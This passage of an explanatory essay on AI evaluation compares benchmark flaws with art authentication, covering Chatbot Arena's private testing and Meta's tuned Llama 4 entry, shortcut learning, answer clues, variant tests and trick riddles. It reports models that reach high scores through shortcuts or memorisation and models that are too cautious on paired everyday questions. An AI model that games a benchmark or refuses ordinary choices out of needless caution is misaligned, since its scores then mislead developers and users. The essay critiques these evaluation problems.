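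Adding more judges can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting was not a dependable way to improve AI judges because their votes weren't independent. The museums had the same problem with the art historians who followed Bredius.

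In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of AI judges look for verdicts that change when they shouldn't, but a good judge must also change its verdict when the answer changes in a way that matters. They tested seven judges on scientific claims that might go beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims altered only the wording or layout, while others made a claim broader or made it sound more certain. Human annotators decided whether each edit of the second kind changed the correct verdict.

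When the judges were set to be about equally steady, they kept their verdict after about 94% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at responding to claims that covered more cases than to claims that sounded more certain. This resembles the problem with the imitation models, whose confident tone helped hide their mistakes.

The human judgments used to check AI judges have a similar weakness. Simple predictors that looked only at surface features matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used collection of comparisons, while choosing at random between two answers would match about half. An AI judge can therefore agree with people fairly often by copying their taste in style, which a developer may mistake for good judgement. MT-Bench is like a reference set that includes some of van Meegeren's forgeries. It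 still contains real information about quality, but agreement with it is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears to be.

### Who gains from the verdict

An expert may also have a financial reason to give a particular answer. Bernard Berenson was the leading authority on Italian Renaissance painting in the early twentieth century, and rich American collectors paid a great deal for pictures he had attributed to famous artists. From 1912, Duveen, who sold many of those pictures, gave him a share of the profits under a secret contract. Attributing a picture to a more famous artist could therefore earn both men more money.

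Berenson didn't always give Duveen the attribution he wanted. They fell out in 1937 over a Nativity that Duveen wanted to sell as a Giorgione, because Berenson insisted it was by the young Titian. The National Gallery of Art in Washington, which now owns the picture, attributes it to Giorgione. So a paid expert can give an honest opinion and still be wrong. But Berenson and Duveen hid their contract from buyers, who could otherwise have asked for a second opinion.

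Chatbot Arena voters have no such stake in the result, but the companies that enter models do, and they had some control over which scores the public saw. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and Google tested 10 over about the same period. A company could see how each variant scored, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

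Choosing the highest score raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. If β̂ is a variant's measured strength and there are N variants that differ at least by chance, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

where E means the average over many repetitions and β̂_k is the score of a typical variant. The researchers tried this on the site with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

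The operators replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. They are right, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. Arena calculates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new users vote after the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates a much larger gain, but its figures are hard to reconcile: its simulation adds about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread of scores, and the size of the gain does depend on that spread. Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is more convincing.

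Variants can also differ in lasting ways. Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is what a benchmark is for. Critics worry that the winner may be best only at pleasing Arena's voters. To test this, they finetuned a model with different amounts of Arena data and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the finetuning mix. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replies that an AI judged the ArenaHard responses, so the experiment doesn't show what human voters would prefer. The experiment does show that a model can improve a great deal on Arena's kind of question without improving on MMLU.

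The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. The paper describes it as a privilege of a few companies, while Arena says that any developer could do it and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. Arena agreed that if a company had tested more than 10 models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model collected 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public response had missed the main problem, because a company can still release whichever model scored highest when only the released model's score is published.

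Meta's entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place in April 2025, also differed from the model that the public could download. A developer who chose Maverick for its ranking would therefore not have got the model people had voted for. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. Meta had labelled it experimental, and the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta's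 plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

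## Telling details and shortcuts

A forger puts the most work into whatever buyers and experts look at first. Giovanni Morelli, who had studied medicine before turning to art, therefore advised looking at the parts that few people notice. A painter thinks hard about a saint's face because the patron will look at it, but he often draws the ear lobes and fingernails from habit, so much the same shapes recur across his pictures. A pupil or copyist also concentrates on the face and draws the ears in his own usual way.

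From the 1870s, Morelli published drawings of the ears and hands typical of various Italian masters, which readers could compare with paintings in galleries. His best-known success was in Dresden, where the museum had catalogued a sleeping Venus as Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian. Morelli recognised it as a Giorgione, and most scholars still credit Giorgione with a large part of it.

The method is weakest inside a workshop, because pupils who learned to draw ears from their master's drawings may draw them as he did. Publishing the method's own drawings also weakened it, because forgers could then look up the right ear and copy it. After that, a right ear was only weak evidence that a picture was genuine, though a wrong one still counted against it. But forgers also have habits of their own, which they may not know about. Van Meegeren gave his false Vermeers the same heavy-lidded eyes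 for years.

### A measurement for drip paintings

Jackson Pollock (1912–1956) poured and flung paint onto canvases on the floor, so his best-known pictures contain no painted ears to examine. They are also unusually hard to authenticate by other means, because he bartered some away without leaving a record, and a film of him at work inspired many people to imitate him with similar paints while he was still alive.

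In 1999 the physicist Richard Taylor and two colleagues proposed that the drip paintings show a habit of the painter's that a computer can measure. They argued that the patterns are fractal, meaning that small parts resemble larger ones. On a coastline, for example, the bends of a single cove look roughly like the bends of the whole coast. In *Fractal Expressionism*, Taylor, Micolich and Jonas call fractals "the fingerprint of Nature".

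The usual way to measure a fractal is box-counting. A computer lays a grid of square boxes over the image and counts the boxes that contain some paint. It then repeats the count with smaller boxes. If L is the width of a box and N is the number of boxes with paint in them, a fractal follows the rule

N ∝ L^−D

where D is the fractal dimension. When the boxes become half as wide, a straight line fills twice as many of them, so D is 1. A solid patch of paint fills four times as many, so D is 2. A tangle of drips lies somewhere in between. If D is 1.5, halving the boxes multiplies the count by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. On a graph of log N against log L, the points for a fractal lie on a straight line.

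Taylor separated each painting into its colours and measured them one at a time. According to Science News' *Fractal or Fake?*, he found that D rose over Pollock's career, from near 1 in the early drip paintings to 1.72 in the late ones. He also found a bend in the graph. Below a certain box size, the slope gave a lower dimension, which he attributed to the way paint drips and spatters. Above that size, it gave a higher one, which he attributed to Pollock's body movements. His group published criteria based on these results. The bend had to come at a box size of more than 1 centimetre, the points had to lie close to the two lines, and both the whole painting and each colour had to pass.

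Taylor's reasoning was a lot like Morelli's. Pollock can't have been thinking about fractals, an idea the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot didn't develop until 1975, and a forger can't measure a canvas's fractal dimension by eye.

A large test case soon came up. Alex Matter, whose parents had been friends of Pollock, found 32 small drip paintings among their belongings, with a note in his father's handwriting. The foundation that looks after Pollock's estate asked Taylor and others for their opinions. Taylor analysed six of the paintings, and none had the fractal characteristics he had found in accepted Pollocks.

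### Doodles that pass

Katherine Jones-Smith was a graduate student in astrophysics when she came across Taylor's work in 2004. She told Science News that "the obvious check" was to make sure that not just any scribble would appear fractal, so she made some scribbles, measured them, and found that they did. She published nothing until she read about the Matter paintings two years later, and then wrote up the result with the physicist Harsh Mathur in *Revisiting Pollock's drip paintings* (2006).

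The online version, *Never mind the Pollocks* (2009), gives the figures for *Untitled 5*, one of the drawings Jones-Smith and Mathur made with a mouse in Photoshop. It met every criterion that Taylor's group had made public. Its fractal dimensions are 1.53 for small boxes and 1.84 for large ones, and its data points lie as close to the fitted lines as the criteria require. Science News' *Never mind the Pollock 'fractals'* describes the drawing at the centre of the critique as a crude picture of stars, which no art historian would mistake for a Pollock.

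Jones-Smith and Mathur also explained why so many things pass. The largest box that fits on a Pollock canvas is roughly a thousand times as wide as the smallest mark. Taylor divided this range between two dimensions, so each line covers a factor of less than a hundred, and many curves look straight over such a short range. To show this, they simulated a random walk of 100 steps. A long random walk of this kind has a dimension of 2, but the short one gave a convincing straight line with a slope of 1.35.

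Taylor replied that the doodles did not have the same characteristics as the paintings, and that his range of box sizes was normal in the field. He said his critics' standard would rule out half the published studies of physical fractals. Jones-Smith said she would be comfortable with that. Mandelbrot took Taylor's side and said he believed Pollocks were fractal. Michael Barnsley, another mathematician, thought the word "fractal" didn't matter for authentication, since the numbers are useful if they differ between artists.

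Barnsley's point makes the dispute about whether the numbers do differ. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss tested this in *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis* (2007). They commissioned nine drip paintings from two local artists and analysed the two whose colours were easiest to separate. Both passed comfortably. Of three genuine Pollocks, *Untitled* (about 1950) and *The Wooden Horse* failed. The third, *Free Form*, passed only under a looser version of the procedure that forces the bend to fall above 1 centimetre. One of the two Matter paintings they analysed also passed under the looser version.

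Micolich, Scannell and colleagues, including Taylor, replied in *Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"* (2007) that they had never offered a "black-box" test and regarded fractals as one clue among many. They also pointed out that some of the fractal dimensions their critics reported were greater than 2, which they called impossible for a flat image and a sign of faulty software.

The second objection is wrong, as Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2008), in *Reply to Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"*, showed with a canvas completely covered in paint. Suppose it is 100 pixels wide. Boxes of 10 pixels fit ten times in each direction, so there are 100 full boxes. Boxes of 19 pixels fit only five times, with a strip left over at the edge, so there are 25. The measured dimension is

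ln(100/25) / ln(19/10) ≈ 2.16

although the true dimension is exactly 2. The software counted correctly, and the error came from the leftover strip.

They also quoted Taylor's earlier statement that "fractality can be identified as the 'hand' of Pollock". He had concluded from fractal analysis that five paintings sent to him were by somebody else. That is hard to reconcile with the later claim that his group had never treated a lack of fractals as a sign that a painting wasn't a Pollock. His group also had not released a table of its measurements or a full description of how it separated colours, so some of the disagreement about particular paintings may come from different methods. Three Pollocks and two imitations are also a very small sample. Even so, a test is weak evidence by itself if its published criteria accept a drawing of stars and reject an undisputed Pollock.

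Taylor was probably right about the Matter paintings anyway, since a Harvard group reported in January 2007 that some of their pigments did not go on sale until after Pollock's death. But a test that also rejects genuine Pollocks will reject many fakes even if it is bad at telling the two apart.

### Later programs

Jones-Smith and her colleagues concluded that fractal measurements should play no part in authentication, even alongside other evidence. Irfan and Stork (2009), in *Multiple visual features for the computer authentication of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings*, thought this went too far. They gave a hypothetical example in which Pollock's oil paintings had a high fractal dimension and his acrylics a low one, while forgers' oils had a low dimension and their acrylics a high one. The dimension alone would be useless, because both Pollock's paintings and the forgeries would include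 high and low values, but an examiner who also knew the type of paint could sort every picture correctly.

This shows that a measurement that is useless alone can become useful when combined with others, but not that this one does. Irfan and Stork found that their programs improved slightly with fractal features, but they had only a handful of paintings. Two years later, AlAyyoub, Irfan and Stork (2011) got about 60% right with standard methods and nearly 75% with an improved one. Shamir (2015), in *What makes a Pollock Pollock*, measured 4,024 features of each image and reached 93% accuracy.

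The largest study so far is *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock* by Smith, Holt and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Taylor. They collected images of 189 Pollocks and 399 works by other artists, cut them into nearly 250,000 square tiles of different sizes, and trained an image-recognition network to give each tile a score from 0 to 1. A painting's score is the average over its tile sizes, and a score of 0.56 or more counts as a match. On paintings kept out of the training, the accuracy was 98.9%. That figure is probably a little high, because they chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on those same paintings and picked the validation set on which the network did best.

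They then ran the kind of check that Jones-Smith had made with her scribbles, testing the network on things that plainly weren't Pollocks. It rejected 87 computer-generated imitations and nearly all of a set of simple test patterns, but it accepted black and white bars of a certain width tilted at a particular angle. A photograph of a thicket scored 0.71, above two genuine early Pollocks, *Water Birds* at 0.56 and *Free Form* at 0.60. A painting made by a swinging paint container scored 0.67, and one by the French artist Henri Michaux scored 0.95.

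Smith and colleagues believe the network relies heavily on fractal structure, because paintings that score high also score steadily across tile sizes. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since a painting can average 1 only if its tiles score 1 at every size. The fractal dimension barely correlated with the score, although they had expected this for the fairly large tiles they used. They recommend combining the score with provenance, materials and expert opinion.

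Fractal measurements capture some differences in how people pour paint. In *A question of Jackson Pollock's balance*, Fairbanks, Viengkham and colleagues (2025) gave 18 young children and 34 adults the same paint, paper and instructions. On average, the children's paintings had lower fractal dimensions and more uneven gaps. But telling the two groups apart is much easier than deciding whether Pollock painted a particular canvas.

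### A horse that could count

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired teacher called Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could often answer strangers' questions when von Osten was away, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans and found that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward very slightly when they finished a question and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans was watching for that movement, which the questioners didn't know they were making.

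*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a similar cue in a benchmark of photographs. One program seemed good at recognising horses. The researchers traced which pixels had contributed most to its decisions and found that it often relied on a small line of text in the corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this text. When the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the program classified the car as a horse.

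Geirhos and colleagues, who trained the network on stars and moons, define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests drawn from the same source as the training examples but fails when conditions change. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple task in which a model sees two numbers, a and b, and decides whether they add up to 10 or more. A model that adds the numbers passes every test. One that has memorised the training examples gets those right and fails on new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. A third model might take a shortcut and answer yes whenever a is at least 5. For digits from 0 to 9, this rule is right for 75 of the 100 possible pairs, and it does even better if the training examples happen to favour it. But it fails when the examiner changes the conditions, for instance by asking about 4 and 9.

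### Answering without the question

Pfungst tested Hans by taking away either the information he was supposed to need or the information he wasn't supposed to have. A partial-input test takes away the needed information from a benchmark. The examiner removes something essential from each item, such as the question or the picture, leaves the rest unchanged, and has a model try to answer. If the model does clearly better than guessing, the remaining part must contain clues. In the train question, for example, a program that picks the most exact option would still get it right without the departure and arrival times.

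Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, ran this test on several popular benchmarks. They finetuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it never saw a question or an image. They used a benchmark's separate training set where one existed. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

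A score of 40% means more on a test with ten options than on one with four. If a model finds the answer to a share s of the items from clues and guesses the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s) × chance, so s = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the scores that Chandak and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Score from the options alone | Share solved beyond guessing (s) |
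|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

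The clues probably come from the way people write tests. The right answer comes from an exam or a real text, but someone has to invent the wrong ones, and increasingly a language model does this. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the options from four to ten, which made guessing harder but also gave a program more machine-written options to recognise. When Chandak and colleagues tested a version of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options, the score from the options alone rose to 61%.

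Removing known clues doesn't necessarily help. In the original TruthfulQA, a program could do well by picking the odd one out among four options. A version made in response has only one wrong option per question, and the finetuned model still scored 83%. GoldenSwag is a set of HellaSwag questions selected to reduce that benchmark's known problems. Models that were simply given the options, without any training, did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but after finetuning the score was higher than on HellaSwag. The selection had removed clues that models could use without training but left others that they could learn to use.

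Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without finetuning, and 41% with it. The higher figure measures how many clues the benchmark contains, while the lower one is closer to what a model finds without being trained to look for them. Neither measures what a model does in the ordinary test, where it also sees the question. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to use the clues then, and one that could guess the answer from the options may still work it out from the question. So we can't tell from the table how many of a leading model's correct answers come from shortcuts, only that its score would be possible with less skill than it appears to require.

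To avoid these clues, Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the correct one. They tried this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a computer can check by fixed rules. They measured agreement with those rules by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A second model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26. In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model had chosen the correct option but couldn't produce the correct answer without seeing the options.

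Some of these shortcuts were legitimate. If a question asks for the solution of an equation, a student can try each option and keep the one that works, which takes real mathematics, though less than solving the equation. Answer matching also has limits. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of these is true?"), and some tasks have so many correct answers that comparing a reply with a single reference answer is harder than checking it directly.

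Medical benchmarks have a similar problem with images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft study, found that leading models often still chose the right answer after the researchers removed the medical image from the question. This is less clearly a flaw than answering without the question, because the written case may describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a good doctor can often name the most likely disease from those. But a hospital that wants a model to read X-rays learns little from questions the model can answer without seeing the X-ray.

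### The length of a news story

A shortcut can also depend on a feature that people don't usually think of as content, such as length. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a language model to tell fake news from real news in Urdu. The fake articles in the training collection averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, because the real ones were mostly short agency reports. The model classified 93% of articles from the same collection correctly. In a second collection, where both kinds of article averaged 160 to 170 words, it labelled 99.7% of articles fake. Only about half were, so its accuracy was no better than chance.

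Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. The model clearly failed, but this explanation is less certain. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to at most 50 words and retrained the model, its score hardly changed. The cut didn't completely remove the difference in length, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. The averages also exaggerate that difference, since nine-tenths of all the articles were under about 200 tokens and a minority of very long fakes pulled the average up. The two collections also covered different subjects, with more politics in one and more cricket and entertainment in the other. A partial-input test that gives a program only the word count would be a more direct check.

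The cause is easier to see in an English collection called ISOT. All its real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and all its fakes come from other websites. Simple programs that only count words and pairs of words sorted them perfectly. A language model trained on the same articles also scored 100%, but only 50% on a collection drawn from several sources. Recognising Reuters' style is enough for a perfect score on ISOT, but a program that does only that would label an accurate story from any other news outlet as fake.

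## Changing the question

ISOT can't distinguish a program that detects false news from one that only recognises Reuters' style, but a false story written in that style would tell them apart. A test can distinguish skill from imitation only where the two would produce different results, and AI evaluators can write such cases on purpose.

### How to build a variant

An examiner can make a variant by changing a number, as when the 9:40 train arrived at 13:25 instead of 13:15. Rewording the question is a weaker test, because it may catch a model that has stored the exact text but not one that recognises the question from its numbers. The examiner can also add an irrelevant fact to the original question, such as the number of carriages on the train. The answer is still 3 hours 35 minutes, but a model that tries to use every number it finds will get it wrong.

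An evaluator can also change the one condition that decides the answer. If clocks at the destination are an hour ahead, the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, although nearly every word of the question is the same. As with the sum 23 + 34, a good set of variants includes some changes that should affect the answer and some that shouldn't.

### Measuring the drop

The usual measure of the result is the drop:

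drop = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the variants

A model that solves 94% of the originals and 80% of the variants has a drop of 14 percentage points. We can attribute the whole drop to memorised answers only if the variants are as hard as the originals. Suppose each problem needs three sums, with two-digit numbers in the originals and three-digit numbers in the variants. Take a model that has memorised nothing and sets out every problem correctly, but gets a two-digit sum right 98% of the time and a three-digit sum right 95% of the time. It will solve 0.98³ = 94% of the originals and 0.95³ = 86% of the variants, a drop of 8 points caused only by harder arithmetic.

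A control group shows how much harder the variants are. It should consist of people or models that can't have memorised the originals, such as a model trained before anyone published them. If the control group drops by 8 points and the suspect model by 14, the other 6 points need another explanation. The control group also has to find the questions moderately difficult, because a group that gets everything right will show no drop even if the variants are a little harder.

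Chance affects scores too. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3 points for an accuracy of 90% on 100 questions. A model whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% on such a test. Comparing each original with its own variants reduces this uncertainty, because a hard problem usually stays hard when its numbers change.

### New numbers in old problems

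The best-known variant test of language models dates from 2024, and its results are now mostly of historical interest. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems told as short stories. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers and filled the blanks in 50 different ways, which gave 5,000 variants. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant fact. Altogether they tested 25 models, including these four:

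| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

One problem includes an irrelevant fact. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Oliver has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models of the time couldn't reason logically and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

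The evidence from new names and numbers is far too weak to support this conclusion. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out that the variants in the benchmark paper's example use larger numbers. The original problem has 62 toys, while the template asks for between 100 and 500. From Phi-3.5-mini's error rate in plain addition, they estimated that it would get all three sums in the problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% of the time with the template's. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark, although the estimate comes from a single template.

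They also found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. But they had no results for individual questions, so they had to treat the originals and variants as unrelated samples. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models, all with freely downloadable parameters, and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. The numbers in the variants were larger overall, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of them.

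Długosz and colleagues then changed how those eight models had to answer, which revealed differences that a single average drop would have hidden. For phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so arithmetic errors probably caused it. For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading before solving the problem, which may have helped the model keep track of what each number referred to. Only gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B seemed to rely on patterns learned in training, and that conclusion rested partly on the lack of any other explanation that fitted.

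In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main point. Their own test compared the variant scores with the score on the 100 originals as if that score were exact. It has a margin of error of several points, so the critics have the better case. Still, most models scored a little lower on the variants, so contamination may have helped some of them.

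The irrelevant facts caused much larger drops, which Ivanova and her colleagues found were significant for every model. But a careful reader may assume that a fact the examiner considers irrelevant, such as some kiwis being small, matters because the problem mentions it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its problems with irrelevant facts, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. These caused a drop almost as large as the original one. GPT-5.5 then checked the 945 usable problems and judged the added fact truly irrelevant in only 117. On those, the models' scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

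GPT-4o also passed the cleaned-up test, so the result is better explained by problems with the original questions than by progress since 2024. But with only 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of three or four points. A second AI checker, which often disagreed with GPT-5.5, would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every mistake in the original study. One problem gave today's prices, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, and o1-preview used last year's prices. Still, the 2024 figures are no longer good evidence that language models can't do school arithmetic when the numbers change.

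### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 riddles found on the internet with altered versions that keep the style and length but remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. A model that reads the question should give the altered riddle a plain answer, while one that responds to the sound of a riddle will still look for a clever one.

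Researchers put each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times. As a control group, they also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, a drop of 34.2 points. The adults' score rose 30 points, from 50.5% on the genuine riddles to 80.5% on the altered ones. Because people found the altered riddles much easier, greater difficulty is not a likely explanation for the models' drop.

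Memorization is a better explanation. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and prompted it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorized well, and less likely to solve its altered version. About nine-tenths of the mistakes on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it had a trick when it didn't.

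Models that remembered the genuine riddles about equally well could score very differently on altered versions. Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. Knowing a riddle by heart evidently doesn't prevent a model from noticing a change to it. GPT-5.4, another recent model, got 43.3% of the altered riddles right.

Some of the altered riddles are odd questions. In one, a boat is filled with people and there is more than a single person on board, and the question is how this is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is full of people, but anyone who hears "How is that possible?" may reasonably assume that there is something to explain. The researchers accepted some alternative answers for this reason, and people did better than the models on the same wording. Still, the test partly measures whether a model guesses what the questioner wants,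 which isn't quite the same as reasoning.

### Walk or drive

In February 2026 another trick question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five got it right every time.

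Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, noticed that even the right answer is weak evidence of understanding. A model may say "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it generally favours driving. To find out which, we can remove the hidden condition that the car must be there. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a model that understood the first question should now say "walk".

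They built 100 pairs of everyday decisions on this plan, with small edits such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on each answer and the edit reversed it. Li and colleagues put every version to ten models seven times. They define a model's selectivity as

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden condition applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same option when the condition is gone. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the original kind right, but its selectivity is 0.

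| | Cautious choice when needed (p_A) | Cautious choice when not needed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models erred more often by being too cautious than by missing the condition. Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions where the condition applies but only fourth on the pairs. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same people's ratings were used to decide which questions stayed in the set.

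A separate experiment shows how a model can be right for a poor reason. With seven open models, the researchers could read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. If s is the strength of a model's preference for walking at distance d, the results roughly followed

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

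where δ is a negative number that hardly depends on the distance. The need to bring the car made every model a bit more inclined to drive, but the distance still had nearly as much influence as it did for coffee. It should have had none. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, said "drive" at every distance. It had so little preference for walking, even for a coffee 10 metres away, that the small push was enough.

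Recent models still miss some hidden conditions, mostly of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. In tests run in July 2026, the ten models together chose correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. When the task was to get new tyres fitted across the street, they said "drive" only 46% of the time. Newer models have largely stopped missing the other kinds of condition, but they often apply conditions that aren't there.

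Paired questions also exposed a fault in the grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers. When its instructions mentioned the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the condition had been removed. With neutral instructions, its grades matched the answer key on every response. An examiner who uses an AI judge on variants also has to check that the judge accounts for the change.

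### Defining a concept and using it

Changing the kind of task is more drastic than changing a word or a number. If someone can explain what a haiku is, most people assume that person can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this assumption holds for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, false fronts put up to look like real villages.

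Mancoridis and colleagues start from why exams work. An exam contains only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person who understands the concept can answer all of them correctly. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. It could then answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept, so exams written for people would be a poor test of it.

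"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether examples fitted a concept, write examples to specification and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

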